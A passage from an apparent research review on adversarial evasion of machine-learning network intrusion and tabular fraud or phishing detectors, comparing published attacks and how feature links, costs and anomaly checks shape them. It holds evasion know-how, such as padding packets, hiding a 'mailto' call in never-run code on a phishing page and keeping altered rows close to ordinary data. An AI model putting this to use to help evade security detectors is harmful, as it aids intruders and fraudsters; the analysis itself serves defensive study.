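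elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, list the features that several published attacks on packets could affect. For an attack that only adds padding, they list five features in UNSW-NB15 and 11 in an improved version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. These lists come from the researchers' knowledge of the field and not from measurements, and the second is probably too short. It leaves out the mean packet size of the whole flow, which padding would normally raise.

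*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) defines a row as feasible if a single set of raw data would produce all of its values. Its attack framework groups linked features into families. Features in a family have to change together, while features outside it can change independently. At each step, the attack finds the feature with the largest gradient. If that feature belongs to a family, the attack first changes the family's representative feature and then recalculates the others. If the result is too far from the original row, it halves the change and tries again.

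FENCE supports several kinds of link between features, including sums, ratios and the rule that a mean lies between the minimum and the maximum. Chernikova and Oprea say the method guarantees feasible rows, but this depends on the researcher listing every link that matters. The row with a largest packet of 400 bytes, for example, satisfies all the obvious rules and is still impossible. Chernikova and Oprea summarise the effort needed to evade a botnet detector by counting actions, and report that an attacker could do it by adding 12 network connections.

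### Side-effect changes

Unintended changes to features are part of the framework by Pierazzi and colleagues for attacks on real objects. For network traffic, its four constraints might look like this:

- Available transformations: a sender might be able to add padding and delay packets but not remove bytes that the attack needs.
- Preserved semantics: no program can verify in every case that the altered object still does its work, so Pierazzi and colleagues rely on a set of tests. For the Slowloris attack, one test could be whether the server still keeps the connection open.
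- Plausibility: an analyst might notice 200 bytes of random padding in an otherwise ordinary request.
- Robustness to preprocessing: a firewall that removed the padding would undo the change to the third packet.

Meeting these constraints can alter features that the attacker didn't intend to change. Suppose the attacker wants a perturbation δ and applies a series of transformations T to an object z, such as a sequence of packets. The extractor then computes

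φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η contains the side-effect changes. In the five-packet example, an attacker who wants to raise only the mean has a δ of +40 in that column. The changes to the total, the largest packet, the standard deviation and the rate make up η. The main example in the paper comes from software. Adding a call to some function means also adding valid parameters and the code that the function depends on, and these may introduce further features.

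Side effects can help or hurt the attacker. Consider a detector that doubles the standard deviation of packet size, subtracts the mean, and raises an alert if the result is above −50:

| Row | Standard deviation | Mean | Score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 200 | −21 | yes |
| Mean edited directly | 89.4 | 240 | −61 | no |
| 200 bytes added to the third packet | 120 | 240 | 0 | yes |
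| 200 bytes added to the first packet | 80 | 240 | −80 | no |

Both real changes produce the mean the attacker wanted, but one makes the traffic look more suspicious than it did originally, while the other works better than the direct edit. If the direct edit had achieved the lowest score allowed by the feature-space constraints, side effects could only have left the score unchanged or raised it.

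The side effects also depend on the traffic that the attacker starts with, so the attacker can't work them out once and reuse them. Enlarging a packet from 200 bytes to 400 raises the maximum packet size in this connection, but wouldn't in one that already contained a packet of 1,400 bytes.

elShehaby and Matrawy prefer the term "collateral damage features". They give the example of raising the longest gap between the packets that the attacker sends, which may also change the flow's duration, its packets per second, and the total and mean of the gaps. They argue that these links hinder an attacker because the gradients may favour incompatible changes, such as a longer duration with shorter gaps. In their reasoning, two linked features have a 50% chance of needing changes in compatible directions, and every further link halves this chance.

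The halving treats the directions as independent coin flips, a rough assumption for a model trained on linked features. The score for how easily an attacker can change a feature gives the links little weight in any case. A feature with no other obstacle stays in the "high" category no matter how many links it has. This seems right, because a link makes it harder to change a feature alone but doesn't prevent the attacker from changing it.

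### A test on Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their framework on Android malware by attacking DREBIN, a linear classifier whose features record whether an app contains certain components, such as permissions or web addresses. The attacker knew the classifier's weights and could add code from harmless apps to a malicious one. The added code was placed behind a condition that was never true, so it never ran.

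They measured side effects in advance. For each of the 500 features most indicative of a harmless app, they extracted up to five pieces of code and inserted each into a minimal app to see which features it added. They discarded any piece that, with its side effects included, made an app look more malicious overall. The attack then disguised a malware app by adding the most useful pieces until the classifier labeled it harmless.

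The attack evaded DREBIN with every malware app that the code-insertion software processed without an error. It was equally successful against Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly to force an attacker to alter more features. The attack did alter more features to evade Sec-SVM, but the general statistics of the finished apps differed little from those of the apps that evaded DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring an attacker's effort by the size of the feature-space perturbation overestimates the hardened classifier's robustness.

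Side effects are probably easier to predict for app data like DREBIN's than for network traffic. DREBIN's features are all yes-or-no values, and the attack only adds code, so any component already present stays present. In traffic, adding a packet can raise one average and lower another.

### Replies, timing and earlier packets

The five-packet example also leaves out several links that exist in real traffic, including the other host's response. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that the receiving system determines the number, size and timing of its own packets. A padded request might get the same reply as before, a longer one or an error message. The list of features that padding could affect in UNSW-NB15 therefore includes the bytes sent by the server. An attacker might not learn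 all the side effects until the server has replied, and might get a different reply next time.

Timing links features even when the contents of the packets stay the same. *NetDiffuser* (2026) notes that the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the gaps between packets all come from the same intervals. Delaying a packet in the middle of a flow lengthens the gap before it and may shorten the gap after it. If the sender delays all the later packets too, the gap after it doesn't shrink, but the flow's duration grows and its rates fall.

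A delay can also affect more than one row. Some detectors divide traffic into fixed time windows and compute a row for each. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) studies attacks on industrial networks where traffic is divided this way. Its extractor computes five features for each two-second window of a flow: the number of packets, total bytes, duration, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets. If the attacker delays a packet from 1.95 to 2.05 seconds, it moves into the next window, which can alter up to ten values across two rows.

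If the delayed packet was the only one in its window, the original row disappears because the extractor doesn't create rows for empty windows. There is then no altered row to compare with the original, so the number of changed features has no clear meaning.

Ennaji and colleagues also checked whether the altered windows were arithmetically consistent. Roughly half of the windows from attacks that edited features directly failed. Some windows recomputed from shifted packets also failed, in a few cases about as often. Statistics computed from an actual list of packets can't contradict one another, so the check must sometimes reject possible windows. Such checks can flag suspicious results, but they don't give an exact count of impossible ones.

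When a detector uses running statistics, changing one packet also alters the feature values recorded for later packets. Suppose a detector keeps an average of packet size and updates it with each new packet, giving 90% weight to the old average and 10% to the new packet's size. Enlarging one packet by 200 bytes raises the average by 20 bytes in that packet's row, by 18 in the next row and by 16.2 in the one after. Ten packets later, the average is still about 7 bytes higher.

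Kitsune, the detector that Clements and colleagues fooled by altering an average of about one feature per row, also keeps statistics that depend on earlier packets. Editing one of these statistics in a single row leaves the next row unchanged. In real traffic, the next row would change too, unless the next packet also changed in a way that cancelled the effect. Altering one feature per row therefore doesn't mean an attacker could produce the same change by altering one packet.

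Some features depend on more than one connection. In NSL-KDD, several columns count recent connections to the same host, so opening a new connection can change the rows of other connections. A researcher who attacks rows one at a time would miss this, even if every altered row were possible on its own.

### From one payment to 250 features

The same problem arises in detecting credit card fraud. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the raw features of a transaction, such as its amount, time and card, from the engineered features that a company computes from them. The paper's data came from a payment network and had about 250 engineered features. A fraudster can influence the raw features directly but has no access to the engineered ones.

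Suppose a fraudster has charged 1,200 to a stolen card in the past hour, including the current payment of 100. If the fraudster reduces that payment to 50, the hourly total falls to 1,150. The card's average payment may also change, as may a score that compares the current amount with the card's usual spending. Changing this one payment could alter as many features as enlarging one packet.

Working backwards from an engineered feature to the raw data is harder. An attack on the table might raise the number of payments by a card in the past 24 hours from 5 to 12. To match this in the raw data, the attacker would have to move seven other payments into that period, which would alter the totals and counts in other rows. There may be no simple set of payments that produces the edited row, even though only one number in it changed.

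Melo and colleagues therefore perturb the raw features and carry the changes through to the engineered ones, a method they call attack propagation. They update categories and locations, shift the time, change the amount, and then, if the fraudster has switched cards, reset any totals that belong to the old card. Sums and ratios are easy to update exactly. Time shifts are harder because they change which payments fall within each period, so the researchers estimate many of the new values with lookup tables and regression models. They drop the engineered features they cannot estimate well this way, so they test a somewhat simplified detector.

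Even raw features can't always be changed separately. Switching to another stolen card can change the card number, the issuer and several other details at once. Melo and colleagues count this as one type of perturbation and set the attacker's costs for such choices rather than for the engineered features. A researcher who has only the finished table can't propagate changes this way, because the table doesn't include the payments or packets behind each value.

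### When a sparse attack is a fair stand-in

A sparse feature-space attack can still be informative if the attacker can change the selected features without affecting others that matter to the model. Pierazzi and colleagues state a theorem for the ideal case, which says that if a feature-space attack succeeds and the attacker knows real transformations that produce any permitted perturbation exactly, then a real attack exists. Digital images come close to this case because an attacker can change one pixel without changing the others. Pierazzi and colleagues accordingly list side effects for attacks on JavaScript and Android apps but none for attacks on images.

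If only some features have this property, the attacker can restrict the search to those, but in traffic it is hard to decide which ones qualify. *NetDiffuser* classifies the smallest packet in each direction as relatively independent of flow-wide statistics such as the mean. In the five-packet connection, for example, changing the packet sizes to 90, 111, 199, 300 and 300 bytes lowers the smallest from 100 to 90. The total, mean and maximum stay the same, and the standard deviation rises by only 0.02. The attacker can therefore change the minimum with almost no effect on these other statistics, but has to resize three packets to do it.

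In a long flow, an attacker can come closer to changing one feature without changing the others. In a flow of 1,000 packets, shrinking one packet from 100 bytes to 60 can lower the minimum packet size by 40%, while the mean falls by only 0.04 bytes. The mean would still count as a changed feature, although a change that small would rarely affect the model's output.

Changing one feature can also affect others through the way machines behave, even when no formula links them. *Comprehensive Botnet Detection by Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2024) adjusts the rate when its attack changes a flow's duration, and the total bytes when it changes the bytes from the source. It makes no such adjustment for the source's window size, which it treats as independent of other features. No formula connects the window size to the other columns, but it limits how much data the other machine may send. A much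 smaller window could make the replies arrive in shorter bursts with more pauses.

The most direct test short of sending packets is to recalculate the linked features and run the model again. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the inconsistency did not cause the error. Zaro's SimBA attack passed this test, but it could alter up to 42 features. A sparse attack might be less stable because its success depends on only a few values. Recalculation also gives a more accurate feature count because it includes the linked changes.

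A sparse attack can fail even when a real attack exists. Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints that real objects impose. A thorough search that finds no such attack therefore rules out a real one, as long as its constraints allow every row that an attacker could produce. A limit on the number of changed features breaks this condition. For example, a limit of four would exclude adding 200 bytes to the third packet, because that single action changes more than four features.

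## Whether changing fewer features makes an attack cheaper or harder to notice

The remaining premise is that an attacker gains something by changing fewer features. The attack might take less money, time or effort, or it might attract less attention. These two benefits don't always go together. For example, an attacker can slow down a port scan by changing only one setting. This may make the scan harder to notice, but scanning 10,000 ports takes nearly three hours at one port per second, compared with under two minutes at 100 per second.

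### When a count measures cost

A simple model of cost gives each feature two prices. One is a fixed price for changing the feature at all, such as the work of writing a new script. The other depends on how far the feature moves:

cost(δ) = Σᵢ (aᵢ · [δᵢ ≠ 0] + bᵢ · |δᵢ|)

Here aᵢ is the fixed cost of changing feature i, bᵢ is the cost per unit of change, and the square bracket is 1 if the feature changed and 0 if it didn't. If every aᵢ is 1 and every bᵢ is 0, the total cost is the number of changed features, ℓ0. If every aᵢ is 0 and every bᵢ is 1, it is the total amount of change, ℓ1. So the number of changed features measures cost only if every feature has the same fixed cost and changing it further adds nothing.

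The sparser attack can easily cost more when some features are more expensive to change than others. Consider again the linear detector with weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, where the attacker has to lower the score by 0.8 and no feature can fall by more than 0.2. Suppose lowering the first feature costs $100 per 0.1 because the attacker has to rent more machines to spread the traffic over. The other three features depend on settings in the attacker's script and cost $5 per 0.1.

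| Attack | Features altered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the first feature by 0.2 | 1 | $200 |
| Lower each of the other three by 0.2 | 3 | $30 |

A fixed cost for each altered feature can reverse this result. If each one also required $100 of programming, the one-feature attack would cost $300 and the three-feature attack would cost $330.

In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) describe earlier work by Kireev and colleagues that measures cost as the money an attacker spends and requires someone to set a price for each feature. Ben-Tov and colleagues object that this takes expert knowledge of each new dataset, so it doesn't work as a general method. That is true, but a general method also has to make assumptions about prices, and those assumptions can be very wrong for a particular attacker.

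For network traffic, it makes more sense to assign a cost to each action than to each feature, as Melo and colleagues did for card fraud. Padding one packet can alter five features, but it is a single action and should be counted once.

### What a defender can notice

The defender never sees the original row, so an altered row can stand out only against other traffic. Whether it does depends on its final values, not on how many features the attacker changed. If the original row was already unusual, as malicious traffic often is, changing more features could even make the row less conspicuous.

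A single change can be very easy to notice if it is large. The one-feature attacks on Kitsune moved a statistic by about four times its normal range, which a simple check of minimum and maximum values would catch.

Smaller changes can stand out if they break a usual relationship between features. Suppose a flow's packet and byte counts have a correlation of 0.9, and an attacker starts from a flow with average values for both. If p and b are the changes in packets and bytes, measured in standard deviations, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average is (p² − 1.8pb + b²) ÷ 0.19. A common rule flags a flow if this squared distance exceeds 6.0, which would happen for about 5% of ordinary flows if the data followed a normal distribution.

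| Change in packets | Change in bytes | Features altered | Squared distance | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 1 | 5.3 | no |
| 0 | +2 | 1 | 21.1 | yes |
| +2 | +2 | 2 | 4.2 | no |
| −2 | +2 | 2 | 80.0 | yes |

An attacker who needs to raise the byte count by two standard deviations should raise the packet count as well. In real traffic, more packets usually carry more bytes, so the second change hides the first.

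Spreading a change over uncorrelated features can also make it harder to notice. Moving ten such features by half a standard deviation each gives a squared distance of 2.5, far below the threshold of 18.3 for ten features. Moving only one of them by five standard deviations is the same total change, but gives a squared distance of 25.

Sparse attacks do better against detectors that add up small deviations across many columns, and dense attacks do better against detectors that look at one column at a time. With 100 uncorrelated features, for example, the threshold rises to about 124, while an ordinary row has a squared distance of around 100. An attacker can then change one feature by more than four standard deviations, which a separate check on each column would probably notice.

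### CaFA

Ben-Tov and colleagues designed their attack, CaFA, to keep both the number and the size of changes low. They argue that changing many features, or changing a few by large amounts, takes an attacker more effort and is easier to detect. CaFA therefore limits the size of each change first and then removes as many changes as it can.

The size limit applies to numeric features and is 1/30 of each feature's range. Within it, CaFA runs a version of PGD adapted to tables, which takes larger steps in features with wider ranges, rounds whole numbers, and always assigns exactly one category to a categorical feature. The pruning follows Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack, freezing the least useful feature after each success, for up to 30 rounds. To rank the features, CaFA gives each feature i the score

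pᵢ = gᵢ · δᵢ ÷ Rᵢ

where g is the gradient, δ is the change and R is the feature's range. It adds up the scores of all the encoded columns that belong to one category, so it keeps or drops the category as a whole.

Ben-Tov and colleagues interpret the size limit as a cap on the effort within each area and the count as the number of kinds of effort the attacker needs. This is a reasonable default, but it assumes that changing any feature by 1/30 of its range takes about the same effort. Ranges depend on extreme values, which are common in network traffic. If the longest flow in a dataset lasted ten hours, the limit would allow the duration of every flow to change by up to 20 minutes, including one that lasted a second.

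Finally, CaFA checks the altered row against denial constraints that it mined from the training data. These rules list combinations of values that shouldn't occur together when one row is compared with another. If the altered row breaks a rule, a solver repairs the row by changing up to half of its features.

To test the mined rules, Ben-Tov and colleagues took a dataset of bank customers and broke relationships they knew to be true, such as the rule that a customer the bank had never contacted before can't have a result from an earlier campaign. The mined rules caught 75.1% of these violations but also rejected 11.7% of genuine rows. The kind of rules used in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* caught just 7.9% of the violations but rejected only 0.9% of genuine rows. Even under those rules, CaFA fooled a phishing detector 87.6% of the time, compared with at most 60% in the earlier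 study. This casts doubt on that study's conclusion that constraints make models robust.

The main tests used three datasets with 10 to 13 features, none of them network traffic. This table compares CaFA, with and without pruning, against MoEvA2, a genetic search that uses the model's output probabilities. The target is an ordinary neural network, and the averages cover only rows that fooled it and obeyed all the mined rules:

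| Dataset and attack | Features altered | Largest numeric change, share of range | Rows that succeeded and obeyed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (10 features), CaFA without pruning | 5.5 | 0.9% | 67.0% |
| Phishing, CaFA | 3.1 | 2% | 58.5% |
| Phishing, MoEvA2 | 2.0 | 20% | 43.5% |
| Bank (11 features), CaFA without pruning | 6.7 | 1.5% | 28.4% |
| Bank, CaFA | 4.1 | 1.2% | 27.3% |
| Bank, MoEvA2 | 2.8 | 7% | 8.8% |
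| Adult (13 features), CaFA without pruning | 5.1 | 1.5% | 32.5% |
| Adult, CaFA | 3.2 | 1.1% | 32.4% |
| Adult, MoEvA2 | 6.0 | 9% | 20.5% |

On the phishing data, MoEvA2 altered one feature fewer than CaFA but made changes about ten times as large, so ranking the attacks by feature count gives the opposite order to ranking them by largest change. Which attack is cheaper depends on how much it costs to alter an extra feature compared with making a larger change.

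Ben-Tov and colleagues report that CaFA alters 15–30% of the features on average, or about two to four, and that pruning cuts the number of altered features by up to half. In their detailed results for this network, CaFA alters 2.1 to 2.9 features before the repair step, which is within that range, and 3.1 to 4.1 (25–37%) after it.

The numeric changes are small partly because the distance measure ignores categorical features, so switching one from "false" to "true" adds nothing to the distance. In the phishing data, half of the features are categorical. Before the repair, the pruned attack on this data moved its most-changed numeric feature by an average of only 0.05% of its range, so it must have relied almost entirely on switching categories.

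Pruning's one clear benefit came before the repair step, when it raised the share of phishing rows that obeyed all the mined rules from 19% to 50%, with smaller gains on the other two datasets. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest this is because changing fewer features disturbs fewer relationships between them. After the solver repaired the rows, pruning no longer increased the share that both succeeded and obeyed the rules, and on the phishing data that share fell.

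### Eleven phishing pages

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether someone could build web pages that matched the altered rows. They took 11 recent phishing pages from the PhishTank archive that their neural network had correctly detected. The original dataset came without its feature extractor, so they wrote one. For each page, they ran the attack on the extracted row, then tried to edit the page's code and address by hand to match the result.

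They built a page that evaded the detector for up to about 55% of the samples, which would be six of the 11. One page, a fake login for services such as Office 365, needed changes to three features. Its address had to grow from 112 characters to 113, the number of digits in the address had to fall from 15 to 14, and the page had to contain a "mailto" command, which sends information by email. They put the command in a function that never runs, so the page looked and worked as before.

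An attacker could make both required changes to the address by replacing one digit with two letters. The attacker would then alter three features with two edits, neither of which sounds difficult.

The hand editing supports CaFA's view of cost to some extent. Ben-Tov and colleagues found it easy to make small changes to an address, but a drastic change might have meant buying a new domain. They also found it simpler to edit only the links on a page than to change several parts of its code that might depend on one another. Attacks that made fewer changes produced more rows that the researchers could build. The mined rules did not increase that number, because they missed some of the subtler relationships, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of links.

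This is good evidence that a low feature count can help when the attacker controls the whole object. A phisher writes the page and chooses its address, whereas someone attacking a server controls only one side of the connection. The test was also small, and it used the researchers' own detector, which had ten features and no other filter behind it. Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that deployed systems often combine such a model with expert-written rules, which could make evasion harder.

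### Staying close to ordinary data

An attacker who wants to avoid notice could ignore how many features change and search directly for rows that resemble ordinary data. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) does this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses a row into a short list of numbers (16 for the Adult dataset) and rebuilds a row from that list. The attack makes small changes to the list until the classifier mislabels the rebuilt row. Because the VAE has learned which values usually occur together, the rebuilt row should look fairly ordinary.

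These are some of the results against an ordinary neural network. An outlier here is a row whose compressed version is unusually far from the average:

| Dataset | PGD: success | PGD: outliers | VAE attack: success | VAE attack: outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Phishing (86 features) | 96.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 17.8% |
| Electricity | 62.6% | 0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
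| German Credit | 89.5% | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0% |

The VAE attack usually produced fewer outliers than PGD, though not on Electricity. It did poorly on German Credit, whose 1,000 rows are too few to train the VAE well. The outlier test favours the VAE attack because it measures distance in the same compressed space where the attack is designed to make only small changes, so a separate detector would give a fairer comparison.

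He et al. then tried to make the VAE attack sparser. On Adult, it altered an average of 4.66 of the 12 features. They added a penalty based on a smooth approximation of the feature count, but the count stayed between 4.65 and 4.88 at every penalty strength they tried. A penalty on the total change, ℓ1, reduced that total from 4.45 to 2.55, but the success rate fell from 51% to 29% and the attack still altered an average of 4.55 features. They also tried undoing the changes one at a time while keeping the attack successful. Across six datasets and three models, this reduced the count in only one case.

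They conclude that most of the altered features are essential to the attack. If so, staying close to ordinary data may require more changes, as in the packets-and-bytes example. But the Adult result has another possible explanation. A VAE rebuilds numbers only approximately, so all four of Adult's numeric features would probably differ slightly from the original even if the attack did nothing. That would account for four of the 4.66 altered features, and a penalty could do little to reduce those four.

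Undoing changes may also fail because the attack's settings require the altered row only to cross the classifier's boundary, so undoing any useful change is likely to push the row back. CaFA avoids this problem by freezing a feature and then running the attack again, so that changes to the remaining features can compensate. He and colleagues don't describe a second search like this, so their results are better evidence that this kind of attack is hard to make sparse than that no sparse, ordinary-looking row exists.

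### Similar counts, different detection rates

A more direct test is to run independent anomaly detectors on altered rows and see whether the number of changed features predicts which rows they flag. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) did this in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* for several attacks on models made of decision trees. One of their datasets, Hate, describes Twitter users labelled by people as hateful or not. The attacker may change 109 of its 115 features.

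Two of the attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, repeatedly query the target model. They start with a heavily altered row that the model gets wrong and gradually move it back towards the original. The others are transfer attacks, which fool a substitute neural network and then send the altered row to the target once. They choose features either at random or by their importance to a model. The detector in this table is an isolation forest, which flags rows that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest:

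| Attack on Hate | Features altered | Queries | Success rate | Successful rows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | about 103 | about 300 | 100% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | about 103 | about 120,000 | 100% | about half or fewer |
| Transfer, random features | about 7 | 1 | 3–14% | 14–29% |
| Transfer, important features | about 7 | 1 | 20–86% | 0–20% |

The attacks that altered seven features were generally harder to detect than those that altered 103, as is usually argued. But the detector flagged all of the Boundary rows and at most about half of the HopSkipJump rows, even though the two attacks altered about the same number of features. HopSkipJump's rows were generally closer to the originals, but it used about 400 times as many queries. Someone monitoring the model's inputs might notice 120,000 nearly identical queries long before the final row arrived.

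The counts largely reflect how the searches work. Boundary and HopSkipJump do little to restore features to their exact original values, so they leave nearly all of the 109 changeable features slightly different. The transfer attacks change up to three more features per round and stop once they fool the substitute model, so changing seven features takes only two or three rounds.

The results on the other two datasets fit the usual argument less well. On a dataset of intensive-care patients, transfer attacks with randomly chosen features altered fewer features than HopSkipJump against most models, but the isolation forest flagged 50–65% of their rows, compared with 20–30% for HopSkipJump. On a dataset of video transmissions, Boundary sometimes altered far fewer features than the transfer attacks, but the detectors flagged up to about a quarter of its rows and almost none of theirs.

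Transfer attacks also need data and computing time, which the numbers of features and queries don't measure. Itzhakev and colleagues gave the attacker 3,320 rows with the same features as the Hate model's training data, as many as they used to train the target. An intruder would rarely have that much data about someone else's network. But transfer attacks save more computing time than the published averages suggest, because the extra models need training only once. Altering a single row took 518 seconds with the query attacks and 244 with the transfer attacks, including 240 seconds to train the extra models. Altering ten rows would take about 5,200 seconds with the query attacks and 270 with the transfer attacks.

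Whether a row stands out also depends on what the defender examines. Itzhakev and colleagues tried a second check that uses SHAP, a method for estimating how much each feature contributed to a model's answer. It flags a row if any contribution lies outside the range found in unaltered rows. Against one model trained on Hate, the isolation forest caught all of the Boundary rows and this check caught only 26%. For one kind of transfer attack on another model, the isolation forest caught no more than about 20% and the SHAP check caught every row. (With 115 features, the SHAP check would probably flag some unaltered rows too, so its high rates need some caution.)

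The check worked better when it compared a row only with others that the model had put in the same class. For HopSkipJump against one of the Hate models, this raised the detection rate from 6.6% to 67.6%. Such a comparison could make sparse attacks on traffic easier to detect. A malicious flow with two altered features keeps its other original values, which may be common among malicious flows but unusual among flows that the model has classified as benign.

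### Passing a change on to other features

A newer attack, described in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), changes more features to keep the row consistent. It first learns from the data which features depend on which others. When it changes a feature, it estimates how the dependent features would respond and changes them too.

In one of their artificial datasets, four features follow the equations x₂ = 2x₁, x₃ = x₂ + 0.5x₁ and x₄ = tanh(x₃), apart from a little random noise. Lowering only x₁ by 0.2 breaks the equations for x₂ and x₃. Adjusting the other features to match lowers x₂ by 0.4 and x₃ by 0.5, and lowers x₄ as well. This changes all four features but breaks none of the equations, so in this example the sparser change is the one that breaks them.

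Zhou and colleagues don't report how many features their attack altered on real data, but they do report how often an isolation forest flagged the successful rows:

| Dataset | PGD | CaFA | Ripple attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 70.2% | 32.7% | 19.4% |
| Loans | 58.1% | 21.3% | 10.3% |
| Intensive care | 90.4% | 63.2% | 33.7% |
| Malware | 75.4% | 39.7% | 23.2% |
| Botnet traffic | 98.3% | 73.7% | 52.9% |

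The ripple attack had the lowest detection rate on every dataset, which suggests that passing changes on to other features can make a row less conspicuous, even though more features change. But the comparison with CaFA isn't quite fair, because Zhou and colleagues allowed changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.5. A single numeric feature could therefore move by half its range, 15 times as far as CaFA's original limit allows. CaFA might have been much harder to detect under that limit. Zhou and colleagues also don't report how often the detector flagged unaltered rows.

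The botnet results, the only ones for network traffic, are the least reliable. In the main test, with the same size limit and an additional limit on implausible rows, PGD and CaFA lowered the accuracy of the five botnet detectors by at most 0.3 percentage points. The detection rates for PGD and CaFA must therefore come from very few rows, unless they include rows that the main test rejected as implausible. The ripple attack worked against some of these detectors, cutting one's accuracy from 95.1% to 14.5%, but it had no effect on two of the five.

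Even the ripple attack often produced impossible traffic. Zhou and colleagues checked its rows against known rules for each dataset, and 51.5% of the botnet rows broke at least one rule, compared with 63.2% for CaFA and 72.1% for PGD. The botnet data has 756 features and 360 rules, including a maximum packet size. The phishing address data has 63 features and 14 rules, and only 4.1% of the ripple attack's rows there broke a rule.

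## What tests under traffic constraints and on real packets show

Published success rates for attacks on network detectors come from very different tests. Some researchers only edit rows in a table, while others follow the altered traffic further:

| Evidence | What the researchers do | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Edited row | Change the numbers and run the model | No traffic may produce the row |
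| Checked row | Also enforce limits and formulas | The checks may miss a contradiction, or the attack may no longer work |
| Re-extracted packets | Change the packets and let the extractor compute the row | The other machine may respond differently, or the attack may no longer work |
| Live traffic | Send the packets and confirm that they evade the detector and still do harm | A real target may use a different detector |

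Changing fewer features doesn't place an attack any further down this table. Vitorino and colleagues, who reviewed 98 publications, call sparse perturbations "patches" and dense ones "masks". Either can break an attack. A Slowloris attack, for example, fails if a patch switches its flow from TCP to another protocol or a mask stretches the longest gap past the server's timeout. Many researchers don't consider this problem. Of the 936 records that the review's search found, 703 applied existing methods without relevant changes.

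### Edited rows and random noise

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) edited rows to fool two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. Such models are pretrained at large scale, then classify new rows by referring to labelled examples, in this case 2,000. The study compared them with XGBoost, trained in the ordinary way. The attack could change every feature, 75 in CIC-IDS2017 and 114 in N-BaIoT, a dataset of ordinary and botnet traffic from internet-connected devices.

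The limit on each change ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 standard deviations. At each limit, Nassiri and colleagues compared a version of PGD with random noise, which moved every feature by a random amount within the same limit. The table shows how many percentage points more often the optimised attack changed the model's answer:

| Model | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | at most 38.0 (limit 0.2) | at most 54.3 (limit 0.3) |
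| XGBoost | at most 38.5 (limit 0.3) | at most 52.0 (limit 0.1) |
| TabICL | 35.1 at a limit of 0.05, 0.6 at 0.5 | 0.1 at a limit of 0.05, 51.4 at 0.5 |

At the largest limit on CIC-IDS2017, noise fooled TabICL almost as often as the optimised attack did, so an attacker would have gained almost nothing from knowing the model. On N-BaIoT, the optimised attack had its largest lead over noise at that same limit.

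The attack and the random noise both change nearly every feature, so no one could have predicted these differences from the number of features changed. With a limit of 0.5, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's predictions on N-BaIoT, and noise changed 26.1%. The noise was also weaker than its limit suggests, because a random amount averages half the maximum. These rates include false alarms about harmless traffic, and Nassiri and colleagues don't claim that real traffic could produce the altered rows.

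In preparing the data, they removed any feature that could classify more than 97% of the rows correctly by itself. CIC-IDS2017 had seven of these, all statistics of packet size, and four describe only the server's packets. A sparse attack might easily fool a detector that relied on one of those four by editing that single number, but to produce the same change in real traffic, an attacker would have to change how the server replies.

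### TIKI-TAKA: 22 features and a limit of 20%

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras check the rows their attacks alter. Their framework, TIKI-TAKA, lets an attack change 22 of the 65 features in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, each by at most 20%. Most of the 22 describe timing, and the rest are packet and byte counts. An altered row fails the check if any feature changes sign, or if a timing feature's mean plus or minus its standard deviation falls outside the range from its minimum to its maximum. If the standard deviation is zero, the related features must not change.

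These checks would reject some flows that can occur in real traffic. For example, gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 9 seconds have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the mean minus the standard deviation is below the shortest gap and the flow would fail. The checks are also looser than real traffic in one way, because the attack may change the average number of packets in each part of a flow and no check compares this with the number of packets per second, which must stay the same. Seven of the 22 features also describe the server's packets.

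Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras ran five attacks on 50,000 malicious flows. The attacks could learn only whether the detector had called a flow benign or malicious. These are averages over three neural networks:

| Attack | Success rate | Average change over the 22 features | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 30.9% | 0.44% | 357 |
| HopSkipJump | 30.5% | 3.22% | 54,093 |
| Boundary | 30.2% | 3.08% | 29,793 |
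| Opt-Attack | 26.1% | 3.18% | 9,496 |
| NES | 16.7% | 3.22% | 94,905 |

Pointwise, the sparse attack, adds noise until the model makes a mistake, then restores the original features one by one wherever the model is still wrong afterward. The paper doesn't report how many features remained altered, but Pointwise's average change of 0.44% over 22 features adds up to about 10%, which could come from changing one feature. Boundary's total is about 68%, so with a limit of 20% per feature it must have changed at least three or four on average.

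Pointwise altered fewer features than HopSkipJump and Boundary but succeeded about as often, which suggests that altering fewer features did not make it easier to satisfy the rules. It also needed far fewer queries, which would matter only to an attacker who could get answers from the detector.

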